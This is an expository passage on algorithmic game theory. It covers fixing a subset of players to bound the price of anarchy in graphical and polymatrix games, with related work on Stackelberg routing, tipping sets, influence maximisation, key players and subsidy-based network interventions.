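Rahn and Schäfer give a simple rule for choosing the players. It applies to polymatrix games in which both players on a link receive the same non-negative payoff. Each player may also get a non-negative bonus that depends only on its own action. The rule starts from any joint action s, ideally the optimum, and fixes the k players who earn the most in s at their actions in s. Every equilibrium x among the remaining players then satisfies

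W(x) ≥ (total payoff of the fixed players in s) ≥ (k/n)·W(s).

To see why, suppose a free player switches from its action in x to its action in s. It would receive its bonus from s, plus at least the payoffs that its links to the fixed players give in s, because those players already play s and its other links can't give it a negative payoff. Since x is an equilibrium, the player must receive at least this much in x. The same lower bound holds for the fixed players, who already play their actions in s. Now sum these bounds over all players. Both players on a link receive the same payoff, so the total payoff all players receive from links to the fixed players equals the total the fixed players receive from their own links. The second inequality holds because the k players with the highest payoffs receive at least k/n of the total.

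If s is the optimum, fixing k of the n players guarantees a price of anarchy of at most n/k, whereas without intervention it can be infinite in these games. For example, fixing 20 of 100 players guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 5. The proof is a smoothness argument, so the bound also covers correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

Finding the optimum may be hard. If a link benefits its two players only when they choose the same action, an algorithm by de Keijzer and Schäfer finds a joint action with at least half the optimal welfare in polynomial time. Starting from that joint action gives a guarantee of 2n/k, which is close to the earlier bound for games where groups of up to k players can switch together.

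The first inequality also explains the results for the path. In ++++ with zero-one payoffs, players 1 and 4 earn 1 each, so fixing them guarantees a welfare of only 2, which is exactly the welfare of +−−+. Players 2 and 3 together earn 4, so fixing them guarantees at least 4, and the actual welfare is 6.

Rahn and Schäfer show that n/k is the best possible guarantee. For example, suppose 101 players are all neighbours who want to match each other, and 50 of them are fixed at +1. If the other 51 play −1, each of them has 50 neighbours playing +1 and 50 playing −1, and so has no reason to switch. Welfare is then 5,000 and the optimum is 10,100, so the ratio is 101/50, which equals n/k. Fixing one more player at +1 would bring the ratio down to 1.

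Without any intervention, all players choose the same action in every pure equilibrium of this game, and the ratio is already 1. The guarantee limits the loss but doesn't ensure that fixing players improves the outcome. In two-action matching games with zero-one payoffs, the price of anarchy never exceeds 2, so a guarantee of n/k improves on this bound only if the authority fixes more than half the players. The guarantee is much more useful in games such as the one with private colours, where the ratio is infinite without intervention.

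Finding the smallest set of players to fix in order to guarantee a given welfare is NP-hard, even when the authority knows the optimum. Rahn and Schäfer's proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link of a graph. They put a new player in the middle of each link. Each original player chooses between its own colour and a private one, and each middle player chooses between the colours of its two neighbours and a private one. Welfare is highest when every middle player matches a neighbour. Fixing the players in a vertex cover at their own colours ensures this. If neither end of some link is fixed, those two players and the one between them can all stay with their private colours and get no payoff.

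### Letting the fixed players go

The authority may not need to fix the players permanently. Rahn and Schäfer suggest releasing them once the others have settled, then letting everyone switch to better actions until the game reaches an equilibrium. On the path, players 1 and 4 both switch to −1 when released from +−−+, which raises the zero-one welfare from 2 to 6.

Rahn and Schäfer write that welfare can only increase after the authority releases the players it fixed. This is true without bonuses, because each switch then raises welfare by twice the switching player's gain, but welfare can fall when there are bonuses. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose action A, and the first can instead choose B for a bonus of 2.1. While the authority fixes the first player at A, the second also chooses A and welfare is 4. After the release, the first player switches to B and welfare falls to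 2.1.

However, at least half the welfare always remains after players make switches that benefit them. The sum of all bonuses and link payoffs, with each link's payoff counted once instead of twice, rises with every such switch. This sum always lies between half the welfare and the full welfare.

### Controlling part of the traffic

Partial control was studied earlier in road and data networks. In Stackelberg routing, an administrator first routes a share of the traffic, and the remaining drivers then choose the fastest routes for themselves. Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, look for the smallest amount of controlled traffic that brings total travel time below its level when everyone is selfish. For parallel links whose travel times increase linearly with traffic, this threshold is the smallest equilibrium flow among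 the links that carry less traffic in the selfish equilibrium than in the optimum.

For example, suppose drivers choose between two roads. When a share x of the drivers uses a road, the trip takes 60x minutes on the first road and 20 + 20x minutes on the second. Selfish drivers split evenly, and everyone takes 30 minutes. The average time is lowest, at 28.75 minutes, when 3/8 of the drivers use the first road and take 22.5 minutes, while 5/8 use the second and take 32.5.

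In the selfish equilibrium, half of the drivers take the second road, which is too few. An administrator must control more than this threshold of 1/2 to improve the outcome. Controlling 40% of the drivers achieves nothing, because the free drivers restore the even split wherever the 40% go. With more than half, the administrator can send so many drivers to the second road that the free drivers cannot restore the even split, even if they all take the first road. Controlling 5/8 of the drivers is enough to reach the optimum.

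Graphical games can have thresholds too. On the four-player path, fixing any single player at +1 leaves the price of anarchy unchanged, but fixing the right two removes the loss completely. The routing formula does not apply here, though. Drivers are interchangeable, so only the amount of controlled traffic matters, while on the path the result depends on whether the two fixed players are in the middle or at the ends. The routing problem also has a single selfish cost to improve on, whereas a graphical game can have many equilibria with different welfare.

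The network's shape affects the worst-case loss in matching games, although it does not in selfish routing, as Kleer and Schäfer (2023) point out in *Topological Bounds on the Price of Anarchy of Clustering Games on Networks*. For matching games where all players have the same actions, Kleer and Schäfer bound the price of anarchy by 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the highest number of links per player in any part of the graph. On a path, ρ is below 1, so the price of anarchy is below 3 however many actions there are. On dense random graphs, it can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

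Congestion games with finitely many players are closer to graphical games. Hoefer studies the minimum number of altruists needed to keep an optimal outcome of such a game stable, gives efficient algorithms for some cases, and shows that others are computationally hard.

### Moving everyone to the highest equilibrium

Choosing which players to fix is better understood in super-modular games, where a player's gain from switching from 0 to 1 never falls as more of the others play 1. Como and colleagues look for the smallest set of players to fix at 1 in these games, allowing indifferent players to switch to 1 as well.

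Checking a given set of players to fix is easy. With 70 players, 20 of them fixed, it takes at most 1,275 best-response checks. Finding the smallest set is hard. Adding players greedily is unreliable because fixing one player may have no effect on the others until a second player is fixed too.

Como and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the set of all players. At each step, it picks a player at random and checks whether that player would be willing to play 1 if exactly the players in the current set played 1.

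- If the player is unwilling, the set stays the same.
- If the player is willing and in the set, the algorithm removes it.
- If the player is willing and outside the set, the algorithm adds it with a small probability ε.

The algorithm can safely remove a willing player, because that player can switch to 1 first, which restores the previous set. Every set the algorithm visits is therefore enough to move everyone to 1.

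The additions keep the algorithm from getting stuck. Without them, on a ring of four players who follow the majority of their neighbours, it might remove players 2 and 4 from the set. Players 1 and 3 then have no neighbours in the set, so the algorithm can't remove either of them, although fixing one player would be enough.

In the long run, the algorithm visits each valid set with a frequency proportional to ε^s, where s is the number of players in the set. On the ring of four, it spends about 65% of its time on sets of one player if ε = 0.3, and 86% if ε = 0.1. With a smaller ε, the algorithm spends more of its time on small sets but takes longer to escape from a dead end.

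A fixed ε works less well in larger games, because there are many more large sets than small ones. On a ring of 70 players, fixing any single player is enough, but with ε = 0.3 the visited sets have 16 players on average. The algorithm returns the smallest set it has visited, which helps, but no known bound guarantees that it finds the optimum in a reasonable time.

Como and colleagues tested the algorithm with ε = 0.3 on majority games on random graphs of up to 70 players, running it for 100n² steps. It performed well on small graphs, where they could compare it with exhaustive search. They also tried fixing the same number of players, choosing those with the most neighbours. On the larger graphs, this brought only about 30% of the players to 1, so the number of neighbours is a poor guide to which players to fix here.

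There is an exact answer if all players are neighbours but some are more reluctant than others. Let F(z) be the share of players who are willing to play 1 once a share z of the others does. The smallest set has

n · max(z − F(z))

players, rounded up, where the maximum is over all z between 0 and 1 (and the answer is 0 if the maximum is negative). Where F(z) is below z, too few players are willing to keep the process going. The best players to fix are the most reluctant ones, since the others will follow of their own accord.

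### Four other notions of influence

*Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) centers on tipping sets, which are sets that pass the commitment test for the target "everyone 1". In one example, ten players each earn 4 for playing 0, and for playing 1 earn the number of others who also play 1. The only pure equilibria are "everyone 0" and "everyone 1", so any single player is an influential set. A tipping set needs five players, because with four fixed at 1 the others earn 4 either way and can stay at 0. Under Como and colleagues' rule for ties, four are enough.

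Heal and Kunreuther prove that if one of the two equilibria is better for everyone, some coalition can tip the game to it under very general conditions. Their work grew out of airline security, where an airline benefits more from investing in protection if other airlines do too. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), they show that the smallest coalition that can tip such a game is also the cheapest.

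Influence maximisation fixes the number of people to choose instead of the outcome to reach. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015) studies how to choose k initial adopters of a product to maximise the expected final number of adopters. In its threshold model, a person adopts the product once enough neighbours have, and never drops it. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm that adds one person at a time achieves at least about 63% of the optimum.

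This guarantee relies on the thresholds being random. Suppose that player C has two neighbours, A and B, and adopts only if both do. If A is the first initial adopter, the total is 1. Adding B then raises it by 2, whereas B alone would add only 1. If C's threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between none and all of its neighbours, A alone gives an expected total of 1.5, and B adds another 1.5. Under random thresholds, the amount a player adds to the expected total never increases as the set of initial adopters grows, and the greedy guarantee follows from this property. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Limitations of Greed*, show that the guarantee is only slightly better when influence runs both ways along every link.

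Target set selection is the version with fixed thresholds, where the goal is to get the whole network to adopt with as few initial adopters as possible. Como and colleagues' problem is of this kind when the players' payoffs can be described by thresholds. They prove that no additional sets of initial adopters would work if players could switch back to 0 along the way.

The key player of Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou is the one whose removal lowers total activity the most. Players choose a level of effort instead of one of two actions, and each player's equilibrium effort is

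a_i = b_i + ρ · (sum of the neighbours' efforts),

where b_i is the effort the player would make alone and ρ is the strength of the influence. On the four-player path with b_i = 1 and ρ = 0.25, total effort is 6.55. Removing an end player lowers it to 4.57 and removing a middle player lowers it to 3.67, so players 2 and 3 are the key players.

On the same path, these notions give several different answers:

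| Notion | Answer on the four-player path |
|---|---|
| Influential set for ++++ | one player from each half: four possible pairs |
| Tipping set | the same pairs, except players 1 and 4 |
| Target set selection, with ties in favour of +1 | any single player |
| Influence maximisation with one initial adopter | player 2 or 3, with 3 expected adopters |
| Key player | player 2 or 3 |

The key player can be the opposite of the best player to fix. Suppose three players are all neighbours, with ρ = 0.25 and b_i of 1, 1 and 2. Total effort is 8. Removing the third player reduces it to 2.67, while removing either of the others reduces it only to 4, so the key player is the keenest one. The rule for moving everyone to 1 instead picks the most reluctant player.

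### Whether the fixed players end up worse off

Irfan and Ortiz address the problem of discontented initial adopters by making the target an equilibrium, but this helps the fixed players only if the others reach it. On the path, if players 1 and 4 are fixed at +1 and the middle pair plays −1, the fixed players match nobody and earn 0 under the zero-one payoffs. Each of them would earn 1 in any equilibrium of the full game.

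Players can also lose payoff on the way to the target. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's games with ten players, playing 0 gives a payoff of 0.5, and playing 1 gives a payoff equal to the number of others playing 1. The first player to switch to 1 gets nothing for one round, but gets 9 in every round after the others have followed. In the version where playing 0 gives 4, five players who switch at the same time lose nothing even in the first round, because each also gets 4 from the other four. An authority could therefore compensate early movers for a limited time, or coordinate their switch to avoid the loss.

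In routing, the reply fails because the optimum is not an equilibrium. In the two-road example, the controlled drivers take 32.5 minutes, up from 30 before the intervention, while the free drivers take 22.5. The controlled drivers would change roads as soon as they could, so the administrator has to keep controlling them.

Another example from Heal and Kunreuther shows that releasing a single player can undo an intervention. Player i, for i from 1 to 10, earns 0.91i for playing 0 and the number of other players who choose 1 for playing 1. If everyone starts at 0 and the authority moves player 10 to 1, player 1 follows, then player 2, and so on up to player 9. Heal and Kunreuther describe "everyone 1" as an equilibrium, but player 10 earns only 9 in it and would earn 9.1 by playing 0. If the authority releases player 10, that player switches back, player 9 then prefers 0 as well, and the rest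 follow until everyone plays 0, which leaves players 1 to 9 worse off than under "everyone 1". If the factor were 0.89 instead of 0.91, player 10 would stay at 1, because switching back would earn only 8.9.

Players can also be content without being better off. After the return to "everyone 0", each player's action is a best response, but nine of the ten would prefer the outcome they just left. Heal and Kunreuther, following Dixit, call this entrapment. An authority that chooses a target for reasons other than the players' payoffs could likewise entrap the players it fixes.

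### Paying players instead of fixing them

Much recent work changes the players' payoffs but lets them choose their own actions. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025), a planner adjusts one parameter of each player's payoff before the game starts to maximize the average equilibrium payoff. A budget limits the average squared size of the adjustments. The model covers finite networks and graphons, which describe the limit of very large networks.

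Fixing a player is equivalent to giving it a bonus for one action large enough that it never chooses another. Much smaller bonuses can sometimes replace fixing more players. On the four-player path, fixing player 1 alone leaves the signed price of anarchy at 3. If players 2 and 3 also receive a bonus of 0.01 for playing +1, players 2, 3 and 4 must each follow the player before them. The ratio, measured by the original payoffs, then falls to 1.

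A planner could also pay for links. *Network Interventions* (Dasaratha and Shah, 2026) studies players who choose both their effort and how much to invest in each link, such as firms choosing their research spending and partners. The planner has a fixed budget for subsidies and wants to raise some increasing function of everyone's effort.

The best policy depends on the value a link has to its two players apart from its effect on their efforts. If this value is zero or positive, the planner should subsidise effort and not the link. This is cheaper because players who work harder also invest more in their links. If the value is negative, a planner who subsidises both players' efforts should also subsidise their link. For students, paying compatible classmates to study together wastes money, but paying those who would not otherwise meet may be worthwhile.

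The conclusion reverses if players form links without considering the later game, and the planner should spend the whole budget on links when they are valuable enough in themselves. Dasaratha and Shah report that Kor, Liu, Zenou and Zhou (2025) study a planner who can change the links directly, and describe the best mix of the two kinds of intervention in terms of the eigenvectors of the original network.

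Dasaratha and Shah assume that the equilibrium varies smoothly with small changes in the subsidies near the best policy, so their results don't cover the sudden jumps between equilibria that tipping sets rely on. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) allows for several equilibria by modelling the players' choices as a supermodular game. In such games, even simple learning rules lead players towards the set of equilibria, though which one they reach can depend on where they start.
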